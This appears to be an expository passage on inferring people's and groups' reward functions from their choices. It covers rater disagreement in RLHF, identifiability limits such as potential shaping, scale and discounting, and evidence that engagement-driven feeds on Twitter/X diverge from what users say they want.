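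Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or from AI judges, not from the raters, so the anchored models learned from an extra source of opinion that the baselines never had. Some of the gain may come from that source rather than from a better estimate of the spread. The estimated spread also reflects both the raters and whatever produced the anchors. Even a spread measured from the raters alone would show that an answer divides people, but not who is on which side.

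### Sixty simulated raters

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, so they knew which group each rater belonged to. One group preferred answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferred answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third preferred technical or formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80 or 85 per cent of the time. They made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts, and the researchers kept a quarter of the raters for testing.

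Gopinadh and colleagues found that a single reward model predicted 46.9 per cent of raters' picks. When they grouped the raters with k-means and fitted three reward models, accuracy rose to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The three groups were equally large, so the original gap does not show a majority overriding two minorities, which is how the researchers interpret it. Something else about the answers or the model must have favoured one group. The single model's score is also consistent with guessing. With only about 240 comparisons, a quarter of the total, guessing would often score three points below 50 per cent.

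In an experiment with programmed groups, the experimenter knows when raters want incompatible things. The experiment can therefore show that a single reward model fails in that case, and measure how much of the loss a remedy recovers. Knowing each group's preference perfectly would give about 83 per cent accuracy here, so three models recovered a good part of the loss but far from all of it. The features used to sort the raters also made the remedy somewhat easier, because they included the length of the answers each rater preferred, and the program had defined the groups largely by that preference.

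An experiment with simulated raters can't show that real raters fall into three groups or differ as sharply as these did. The program gave everyone in a group the same preferences, so all lasting disagreement was between groups. Among real people, much of the disagreement may be within groups.

### How much do demographic groups explain?

To compare the two sources of disagreement, an analyst can divide the weight of rater $i$, who belongs to group $g$, into three parts:

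$$\theta_i=\mu+a_g+b_i,\qquad \text{share explained by groups}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

Here $a_g$ is what the group shares and $b_i$ is what is particular to the person. Suppose two equally large groups have average weights of +0.4 and −0.4 on concise answers, and individuals vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1. Concise answers win about 58 per cent of comparisons in one group and 42 per cent in the other. With enough raters this difference would be highly statistically significant, yet group membership explains only 14 per cent of the variation in weights. Estimating $b_i$ again requires several comparisons per rater.

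Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, the largest recent test with real demographic groups. Each participant talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and chose between them. The study's version of the Bradley-Terry model allows ties and gives each of 28 chatbots an overall score, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

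These shifts are good evidence that age groups choose differently, but they are a poor measure of how much the groups' rewards differ. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots had nearly equal scores, so a small change in score could move a chatbot several places. Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health, for example, a chatbot that handles health questions well would rise in their ranking even if old and young judged each answer alike. And since the model has no term for the individual, it treats two people of the same age, ethnicity and politics as having the same taste.

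Research on labelling tasks other than comparing AI answers gives mixed results. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that ethnicity and gender are consistent sources of polarised labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that individual annotators have stable tendencies, that group identity does not uniformly predict how a person labels, and that adding demographic information to a model may bring limited gains.

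In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing individual differences in chatbot use. They invited 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to try four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One was a generic model. They trained another on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third, the personal version, also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth, the prompted version, received a written description of the participant.

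| Version | Favourite after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on pooled and personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the personal version's gain in rating therefore came with pooled training alone. After a full conversation, the pooled and personal versions no longer differed significantly in how often people ranked them first. Some of what remains is noise that no model could predict, because people's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on a favourite only 69 per cent of the time.

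Kirk and colleagues did not train a version for each demographic group, so the experiment doesn't show what share of the disagreement group membership explains. It does suggest that the share of usable disagreement is modest. A model fitted to each person can pick up what that person shares with their group, so strong group differences should have produced a larger gain from personal training. This inference is tentative because PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person, and a model that pooled them by group might have found a pattern too faint to detect in any one person's data.

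Versions of the model prompted with only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment, received an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for versions whose prompts also summarised the person's earlier preferences. This suggests that individual information is more useful than group labels. However, shorter answers explained much of the prompted versions' low scores, and after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, these versions no longer ranked significantly below the generic model.

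The answers that people compared in PRISM may also have hidden some of the differences between those people. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) cites a finding that these answers, though they came from 21 language models, were much alike at the socio-cultural level. If both answers express the same view on religion or family, two raters with opposite views on that subject can't show their disagreement by choosing between them.

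## Which parts of a group's reward can behaviour not settle?

Even unlimited data on a group's behaviour can't fully determine its reward function, because different reward functions can lead to the same choices. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. More users and longer histories reduce sampling error, but they don't help with a quantity that isn't identifiable. Determining it requires a different kind of data or an assumption.

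### Counting what a log can fix

Take the softmax rule with choice consistency set to 1. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions in the same situation then gives the difference between their long-run values:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

Behaviour reveals at most a user's policy, the probability that they take each action in each situation. This is not enough to determine their rewards, because a policy contains fewer free numbers than there are unknowns. With $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions in each, a policy has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, since the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The unknowns are $|S||A|$ rewards, $|S||A|(|S|-1)$ probabilities that the user assigns to transitions between situations, and a discount factor. With two situations and two actions, the policy has 2 free numbers, but there are 9 unknowns: four rewards,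 four transition probabilities and the discount factor.

Analysts usually shorten the list by taking the discount factor as known and assuming "rational expectations", which means that users' beliefs match the transition probabilities in the log. In the small example, this still leaves four rewards to recover from two numbers. In general, the shortfall is one number per situation.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example in which the reward of every action is the logarithm of its observed probability, $\hat r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. The value of every situation is then $\ln\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\ln 1=0$, so the future doesn't affect which action is chosen, and the softmax rule returns the observed probabilities exactly. This reward function fits any behaviour log perfectly, whatever the users wanted, and using it amounts to assuming that nobody looks ahead.

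### Two reward functions with the same choices

Suppose a video app has a home page and a series page. On the home page, users can stay or open a series. On the series page, they can play the next episode, which keeps them there, or go back. The discount factor is 0.5. Here are two reward functions for this app:

| Click | Enjoys episodes | Hates leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Home page: stay | 0 | 0 |
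| Home page: open a series | 0 | 1 |
| Series page: play the next episode | 1 | 0 |
| Series page: go back | 0 | −2 |

A user with the first reward function enjoys every episode. A user with the second likes starting a series, gets nothing from further episodes, and finds it painful to stop. Yet both open a series 59 per cent of the time and play the next episode 79 per cent of the time, so we can't use this app's logs to determine which reward function a user has.

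The second column comes from the first by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each situation and set

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

In the example, $h$ is 0 for the home page and 2 for the series page. Users receive the discounted $h$ of a page when they move to it and lose that page's $h$ at their next click. These amounts cancel along any path, except for the $h(s)$ subtracted at the starting point. Every action available there therefore loses the same long-run value, so the differences between actions don't change, and neither do users' choices. Since $h$ contains one free number per situation, shaping accounts for the whole shortfall in the count above.

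The two reward functions predict different behaviour when the app changes. If the service now returns users to the home page after every episode, both actions on the series page lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards matter. The user who enjoys episodes then plays the next one 73 per cent of the time, and the user who hates leaving plays it 88 per cent of the time. An analyst who chose either reward function because it fitted the old log could mispredict this rate by 15 percentage points.

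### What different kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds. The table gives the main results for situations that users can reach.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
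| Softmax choices, with known consistency | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same $h$ at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory pieces of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of such pieces | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes everything except their order and which are zero |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole trajectories | Scale, and shaping with the same $h$ at every starting point |

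Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, which reveal only which of two pieces is better. If people err less often when more is at stake, how often they err also reveals how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact formula for the errors. The fourth row also requires people to compare single steps with one another and with no step at all, which is more than raters of chatbot answers usually do.

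If a reward can depend on where an action leads, the first two rows also leave open the reward for each outcome, because behaviour fixes only the average over the possible outcomes. Take a "surprise me" button that leads to a good item or a bad item with equal chances. A user who values the items at 2 and 0 presses it as often as a user who values each at 1. If the service improves the button so that it finds the good item nine times out of ten, its average value rises to 1.8 for the first user and stays at 1 for the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function that fits the old app perfectly can have any average reward for the actions whose outcomes have changed.

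Every reward function that fits a group's softmax choices has the same optimal policy in the app where those choices were observed, so someone who only wants that policy can ignore this ambiguity. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the group values or how it would respond to a redesign.

### Whether two groups' weights share a unit

Suppose group A picks the documentary 73 per cent of the time and group B picks it 62 per cent of the time. With choice consistency $\beta$ fixed at 1 for both, the weights are 0.99 and 0.49, so B seems to care half as much about documentaries. But since choices fix only the product of $\beta$ and the weight, the comparison really reads

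$$\frac{\theta_B}{\theta_A}=\frac{0.49}{0.99}\times\frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}.$$

B's preference is half as strong as A's if both groups choose equally consistently, equally strong if B is half as consistent as A, and twice as strong if B is a quarter as consistent. B's members might choose less consistently because they watch while cooking, or because they share a television and so have reasons for their choices that the log doesn't record.

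Longer sessions don't help determine the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ and dividing $\beta$ by $c$ also multiplies every long-run value by $c$, so the product $\beta Q$ and all the choice probabilities stay the same. This holds for any number of situations and in any app. Skalse and colleagues omit scale from their second row only because they take $\beta$ as known there.

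B's members may instead be as keen and consistent as A's but disagree with one another. If 76 per cent share A's taste and 24 per cent have the opposite taste, the group again picks the documentary 62 per cent of the time. Unlike a difference in consistency, this split would show up in repeated choices by the same people.

Comparisons within a group are safer, because $\beta$ cancels from the ratio of two weights. Suppose A's weight on price is −0.50 per pound and B's is −0.25. Dividing each group's documentary weight by the size of its price weight shows that both groups would give up about £2 for the documentary. If B's price weight were also −0.50, B would give up only about £1. A difference in consistency could not explain that gap, so the groups would have to differ in how much they value the documentary relative to money.

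To turn such trade-offs into strengths of preference, the analyst has to assume that something is worth the same to both groups. Analysts usually choose money, but a pound probably matters more to people who have fewer of them, so a poorer group may offer less for a documentary it wants just as much. Another convention gives each group's best outcome a value of 1 and its worst 0, which assumes that both groups have the same amount at stake. The analyst can't test any of these assumptions by observing the groups' choices. A claim that one group wants something more than another does, or that a gain to one group outweighs a loss to the other, therefore depends partly on which units the analyst chose.

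### Foresight, beliefs and options that look like taste

Groups can also appear to want different things when they differ only in how much weight they give to the future. In the earlier two-screen session, choosing the documentary led to a better second screen. Suppose groups A and B both have a weight of 0.77 on documentaries. Members of A apply a discount factor of 0.5 to the second screen and choose the documentary on 73 per cent of first screens. Members of B don't look ahead and choose it on 68 per cent. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 for everybody gets the right weight for A but 0.60 for B, and wrongly concludes that the groups' tastes differ.

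B's members could also care about the second screen as much as A's do but not have noticed that their choices affect it. They would still choose the documentary 68 per cent of the time, so an observer cannot tell from these choices whether they are impatient or mistaken about what their choices affect.

When the analyst already knows what people want, their choices can reveal their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treats winning the game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0, a more obvious goal than those behind most user logs. With these rewards fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the directions in which players serve show how they think each serve affects their chances.

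Missing information about the available options can have an equally large effect. Suppose B has the same taste and consistency as A, but on 15 per cent of B's screens the documentary was below the visible part of the page. B's members would choose it on 73 per cent of the screens where it was visible, which is 62 per cent of all their screens. The page layout would then explain the whole gap between the groups. The service could have recorded the layout, unlike the members' consistency.

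### When people discount the future unevenly

Exponential discounting, the standard assumption, shrinks a reward by the same factor for every extra step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider other patterns, especially hyperbolic discounting, which behavioural scientists often find describes people better. The simplest hyperbolic form multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$.

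Their example is a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30, and going home 0. Before buying, the full plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home looks better.

The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this reversal. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees the change of mind and never buys. All three have the same rewards and discount function, but a method that sorts people by behaviour would put each in a different group.

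An analyst who assumes exponential discounting would misread the naïve person. The analyst would conclude that someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home had planned to do so, and since that plan is optimal only if the fee is no loss, that the person doesn't mind paying for a gym they never use. Whether a service should act on the person's plan or their later choice is a separate question, which also arises when users regret their engagement.

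Skalse and Abate prove that even an analyst who knows the discount function, and knows whether people are naïve or sophisticated, can identify the reward from softmax choices only up to an adapted form of the usual potential-shaping ambiguity. They also show that this ambiguity matters in nearly every environment with sessions of limited length. If two discount functions give the next step different weights relative to the present one, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under one discount function and different behaviour under the other. An analyst could therefore model impatient users correctly, collect unlimited data, and still be unable to predict what those users would choose if they were more patient.

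These theorems describe the best case, in which people choose as the model assumes. Skalse and Abate leave the effects of assuming the wrong discount function to other work, and Skalse and colleagues note that people are rarely either perfectly optimal or perfectly softmax. A wrong model adds further errors. Assuming the wrong $\beta$ for a single group multiplies all its inferred rewards by the same number, which leaves its best policy unchanged but distorts comparisons with other groups. Assuming the wrong discount function can change even what a single group appears to want, as it does for the gym member.

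### When choices can reveal a mixture of types

An analyst without labels must also ask whether the data could single out one set of groups. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, study this for "types", each defined by the probabilities with which its members choose the available options. If $M$ is a table of these probabilities, with a column for each type, and $\pi$ now lists the types' shares of the population, the overall choice shares are

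$$p=M\pi.$$

They assume that the analyst knows which options each type might choose, but not how often. Their main condition is that every type can be matched to a different option that its members sometimes choose. If such a matching exists, then for nearly all values of the unknown probabilities the columns of $M$ are linearly independent, so only one set of shares solves the equation. If none exists, the shares are never identifiable. For example, people who dislike documentaries and people who never notice them may both choose only clips. No matching can then give these two types different options, so their shares can't be recovered from such choices.

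A matching doesn't supply the probabilities in $M$, and each group's inferred share of the population depends on them. Suppose that 58 per cent of choices are documentaries. Documentary fans make up 60 per cent of the population if they and clip fans each choose their favourite 90 per cent of the time, but 63 per cent if both do so 80 per cent of the time.

To recover the probabilities as well, Kops and colleagues use three choices by each person, such as one on each of three evenings. With two types and two options, the analyst needs seven numbers: the share of people in one type and, for each type, the probability of choosing the documentary on each evening. Three evenings can unfold in eight ways, so the log gives seven free proportions. Two evenings aren't enough, because the analyst would need five numbers and have only three free proportions.

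The general condition depends on how many types are "matchable" on each of the three occasions, meaning the largest number $k$ such that any $k$ types can be matched to different options they might choose. The three numbers must add up to at least $2r+2$, where $r$ is the number of types. Two types with two options on each occasion give $2+2+2=6$, which is just enough. Three types need a total of 8. Two options per occasion give at most 6, but three options that every type might choose give 9.

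The result can fail at exceptional values, such as when both types behave identically on one of the evenings. It also requires that a person's choices be independent once we know their type. A recommender that changes tomorrow's screen in response to tonight's choice can break this condition, and so can a mood that lasts all week.

The method recovers a set of unnamed choice patterns. Inferring a type's reward function from its choice pattern raises all the problems of shaping and scale again.

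### Data and assumptions that narrow the answer

Watching the same people in a changed environment can remove the ambiguity that shaping causes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and co-authors that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the rewards up to a constant. The redesigned video app is an example. Before the redesign, both reward functions predicted that users would play the next episode 79 per cent of the time. Afterwards, one predicts 73 per cent and the other 88, so we can use the new log to distinguish them. For these two versions of the app, the only $h$ that leaves behaviour the same in both is a constant.

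Services already run experiments of this kind when they test layouts on random samples of users. The result requires that people's rewards stay the same and that they understand how the new version works, which is doubtful in the first days after a redesign. Varied environments still don't determine the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by $c$ and dividing $\beta$ by $c$ leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment.

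Another remedy is to find an anchor action in each situation, meaning an action whose reward the analyst already knows. This supplies the one missing number per situation. In the video app, setting the rewards of staying on the home page and going back to 0 selects the user who enjoys episodes. The serialised fiction study mentioned earlier did the same by fixing the value of giving up a story at 0.

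A wrong anchor doesn't show up in the model's fit to past behaviour. If users hate leaving, perhaps because every episode ends on a cliffhanger, the anchored model still fits the old log perfectly, but it predicts 73 per cent after the redesign when the correct figure is 88. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. Comparing strengths of preference between groups requires another anchor, because a zero point alone doesn't fix the unit.

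Restricting the form of the reward can also help. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and co-workers with a simulated four-legged robot. A reward learned together with the training environment failed when they disabled two of the robot's legs. A method that separated the reward from a shaping term allowed the robot to learn a new way of crawling. That method's guarantee holds only if the environment has no randomness and the reward depends only on the situation. The second condition does not hold for users who pay for episodes or dislike clicking, because their reward also depends on what they do.

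If none of these remedies is available, the analyst can report every reward function that fits the behaviour. Suppose that the 73 and 62 per cent for groups A and B came from first screens of the two-screen session, and that nobody knows how far ahead users look. As the discount factor goes from 0 to 1, A's weight falls from 0.99 to 0.63 and B's from 0.49 to 0.32. These ranges don't overlap, so A likes documentaries more however far ahead each group looks, provided the groups are equally consistent and understand the app equally well. Knowing what the ranking depends on is more useful than having a single pair of weights.

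Some predictions are the same for every reward function in the set. If the service makes the next episode less attractive by a known amount, say by adding an advert worth −0.5, both users of the video app react identically. Shaping doesn't alter the effect of such a change as long as each click still leads to the same page. An analyst can therefore predict the advert's effect without deciding whether users enjoy episodes or hate leaving. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and co-authors that shows more generally which predictions don't depend on the choice of reward function within the set.

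### Separating what people like from whom they care about

When people act together, their choices can reflect concern for others as well as their own tastes. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two by observing the same people in different teams. They assume that person $i$ in a team of $n$ acts on the reward

$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k,$$

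where $r_i$ is the person's own, or "intrinsic", reward and $\lambda_i$ is their level of altruism. A level of 0 means that the person ignores the others, 1 means that they value the others' average reward as much as their own, and a negative level means that they want the others to do badly.

Consider a parent who chooses between a cartoon and a drama for two people. The child values the cartoon 2 more than the drama, and the parent picks it 73 per cent of the time, which implies a total lead of 1. The parent may like cartoons or may be giving up something for the child. Evenings with a partner who values the cartoon 1 less than the drama separate the explanations:

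| Parent's own lead for the cartoon | Altruism | Cartoon with the child | Cartoon with the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| −1 | 1 | 73% | 12% |

In longer interactions, changing a player's teammates also changes the player's environment, because what happens next depends on what the teammates do. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that with a single team, behaviour cannot distinguish between intrinsic rewards that differ by potential shaping, even if the analyst knows everyone's altruism. If every player appears in two teams, and the teams change the consequences of the player's actions enough, the data identify altruism exactly and intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One extra player can be enough, since in the best case three different teams let everybody play twice.

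They tested this on simulated players with known rewards, keeping the total number of demonstrations the same whether they came from one team or several. One of their methods directly fits rewards under which the players' softmax choices are in equilibrium, meaning that each player responds to how the others behave. The other, which they call policy-oriented, first estimates each player's policy and then searches for rewards under which those policies are nearly stable. The table shows the error in estimated altruism, where 1 is the error expected from random guessing.

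| Test | Method | One team | Several teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random three-player games | Policy-oriented | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Random three-player games | Direct | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Two-player kitchen | Policy-oriented | 0.076 | 0.008 |

The policy-oriented method improved greatly with varied teams, and its error in intrinsic rewards fell by 86 per cent in the random games. The direct method was already accurate with one team, and varied teams improved it by less than two standard errors. The direct method had an advantage because the simulated players followed exactly the kind of equilibrium it assumes.

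The kitchen test shows that confusing the two motives can make an AI partner unhelpful or even harmful. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One had a reward for cooking, one for delivering and one for both, and all were selfish or slightly spiteful. The researchers then replaced a chef with an AI partner that acted on the inferred rewards, and they chose how altruistic it was. When an earlier method inferred the rewards from only one pair, making the partner more altruistic did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, the partner helped almost as much as one that knew the true rewards.

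All the players in these tests were programs. The model also relies on two strong assumptions about people, that they know what their teammates want and that they are equally altruistic towards everyone. A parent who gives way to a child but not to a partner would violate the second assumption, and the table for the cartoon would then lead to the wrong conclusion.

Altruism in this model is also an exchange rate between two people's rewards, so the two rewards need a common unit. The identification proof assumes that all players have the same known $\beta$, and the simulation gave all players' rewards the same unit. In the family example, the analyst might have estimated the child's lead of 2 from choices the child made alone, with $\beta$ set to 1. If the child's true $\beta$ were 0.5, the lead would be 4, and a parent with no taste of their own for cartoons would have an altruism of 0.25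 instead of 0.5.

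## When does behaviour misstate what a group wants?

The example of the gym member who bought a membership and then went home left open whether a service should act on people's plans or their later choices. The same question arises when someone means to watch one video and watches six. A reward function fitted to that session must give the later videos a high value to predict that the user kept watching. The next morning, the user might wish they had stopped after the first. The reward function that best predicts a group's choices can therefore differ from the one its members would endorse on reflection. Unlike the mathematical ambiguity of rewards, this gap would remain even if the data determined the predictive reward function exactly.

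### More viewing, less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this gap can arise even when a company only wants to help its users, rather than profit from their wasted time, as long as it treats what they do as what they want.

In their model, each user is made up of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. If a video appeals to system 1, which happens with probability $p$, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each video, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. Until it has had enough, it gets an average value of $v$ from each video, and every video costs it $W$, the value of spending the time elsewhere. A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted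 part, and on average

$$\text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Suppose that $v=1.5$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, and that system 1 plays no part ($p=0$). The user watches five videos on average, with a benefit of 2.5. A change to the app then raises the average to six. This could be because better videos raised $q$ to 0.83, in which case the benefit rises to 3, or because the videos only became harder to put down, with $p$ rising to 0.5, in which case the benefit falls to 1.5.

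If $p$ keeps rising, sessions lengthen to 7.5 videos at $p=0.71$. The user's benefit is then zero, and at any higher $p$ the user stops visiting. A service that maximises session length would therefore raise $p$ until this user is about to quit. But Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that compelling content is always bad, since it may also be more enjoyable. If $v$ rises with $p$ as $1.5+0.8p$, the benefit rises to 3.5 at $p=0.5$ and then falls.

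Two user groups could both average six videos a session even if one gets a benefit of 3 and the other gets 1.5. An analyst who inferred their rewards from session length would call them equally satisfied.

The model shows that viewing and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It also counts only system 2's preferences as the person's own, so it assigns no value to the fun of an unplanned sixth video. That is a moral judgement, and many people would reject it for an evening when they have nothing else to do.

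### What Twitter users said they wanted

One way to look for a gap between what people do and what they want is to ask them about the items that an engagement-based system picked for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Because everyone rated both sets, the study compares two selections for the same person and does not test the effects of using either feed over time.

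| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own political out-group | −0.17 |

Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Across all tweets, participants also liked the tweets it selected slightly better than the latest ones, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. It was a poor guide for political tweets, which people may stop to read or answer because they are annoyed.

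Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so what people endorse for themselves can still be bad for everyone else. The ten tweets came from a pool of about twenty per person, half of which the engagement ranking had chosen, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results.

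Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for differences between groups. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the user's own. For the values that the ranking promoted, the correlation was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the study was repeated, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, so the gap between the parties is better supported than a negative correlation for both.

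They suggest that replies are part of the cause. The posts that Democrats liked or reposted tended to fit their values (0.25 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07). X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so if Democrats often reply to argue, the ranking would show them more posts to argue with. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on a sample of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only about 65 of the 961 were replies.

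In a field experiment for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The alternatives promoted posts likely to reduce political hostility, or added news. With the alternatives, average time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and the experiences people reported worsened by 0.04 standard deviations. Time on X thus rose while reported experience got slightly worse, although the people who stayed longer may not be the ones who enjoyed it less. The experiment did not test Milli and colleagues' proposal to rank posts by what users say they want, because none of the alternatives did this.

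### Users who are still learning

Behaviour can also mislead when people have no inner conflict but don't yet know what they like. Suppose a new user chooses between documentaries and clips at random for 40 evenings, finds that documentaries are better, and then picks them 73 per cent of the time. After 100 evenings the log contains about 64 documentaries, which gives an estimated weight of 0.57 instead of 1.0. After 1,000 evenings the estimate would be 0.95. An analyst who compared new users with old ones would therefore mistake a difference in experience for a difference in taste.

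Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask when an observer can recover the rewards of someone who is learning in this way. The observer sees the person's actions but not how much they enjoyed the results. They consider two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner may explore in any way, as long as the average reward lost by not always taking the best option shrinks to zero. A softmax learner applies the softmax rule to reward estimates that become more accurate over time.

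They measure the observer's error in three ways. Success means that the average error per step goes to zero as the person keeps choosing.

| Error measure | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost by taking the option the observer thinks best | Guaranteed to vanish | Conjectured |
| Gap between predicted and true softmax choice probabilities | No general guarantee possible | Conjectured |
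| Largest error in the estimated value of any option | No general guarantee possible | Guaranteed to vanish |

For the no-regret learner, the observer can assume that the person's latest choice is the best option. The observer's total loss is at most slightly more than the learner's own. But once the person picks documentaries every night, their choices, like any error-free choices, show only that documentaries are their favourite.

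The softmax learner's continuing mistakes also show how strong the preference is. The observer can therefore choose rewards that reproduce the share of times the person has picked each option so far, as in the 1,000-evening example. For one-off choices, if the error in every option's value is small, the other two errors are small too, so the conjectures are about how quickly the errors shrink.

These guarantees depend on the person eventually learning what each option is worth. A recommender that stops offering documentaries after a few early rejections can prevent this learning, and the log would then show a settled preference for clips.

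### Systems that change what they measure

A learner gets closer to a fixed reward function, but a recommender may also change the reward function itself. Suppose a user starts with a weight of +1.0 on documentaries and, after months of mostly seeing clips, ends with −0.5. A pooled estimate would not describe the user at either time. Fitting the periods separately avoids this but raises the harder question of which weight to use when judging the recommender, and the user's choices cannot settle it. An evening of clips is a loss under the earlier weight but a gain under the later one, so using the later weight makes the recommender that caused the change look successful.

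An experiment on X shows that a ranking can have lasting effects on behaviour. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. The share who followed a conservative account also rose, from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, and they kept following the accounts they had found through the ranking.

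Someone who now infers these users' tastes from the accounts they follow would partly measure the ranking's earlier effects. This also makes the chronological feed a weaker record of deliberate choice, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge about their own baseline. It is less clear that anyone's reward function changed, since some users may have learned about accounts they would always have liked. Random assignment can show that the feed caused the new behaviour, but not which explanation is right, because the behaviour looks the same under both.

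Comparing user groups can mislead when their members have different histories on the service. If group A has spent three years using a recommender that shows many clips and group B joined last week, the recommender may have caused the difference between their inferred reward weights. Comparing people who have been members for the same length of time helps only if the service showed both groups similar content.

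### Groups that leave no data

People who quit a service drop out of its log, and those who dislike it most are likely to quit first. In the two-system model, suppose that groups A and B are equally large and differ only in the value they get from each video, 1.5 for A and 1.2 for B. The service then makes its videos harder to put down, raising $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6. A's benefit falls from 1.8 to 1.0, and B leaves because its benefit would be −0.5. Total viewing falls by 43 per cent, but the average session among active users grows from 5.7 videos to 6.5, which could be mistaken for success. Because B is missing from the new log, any reward function fitted to it describes only A.

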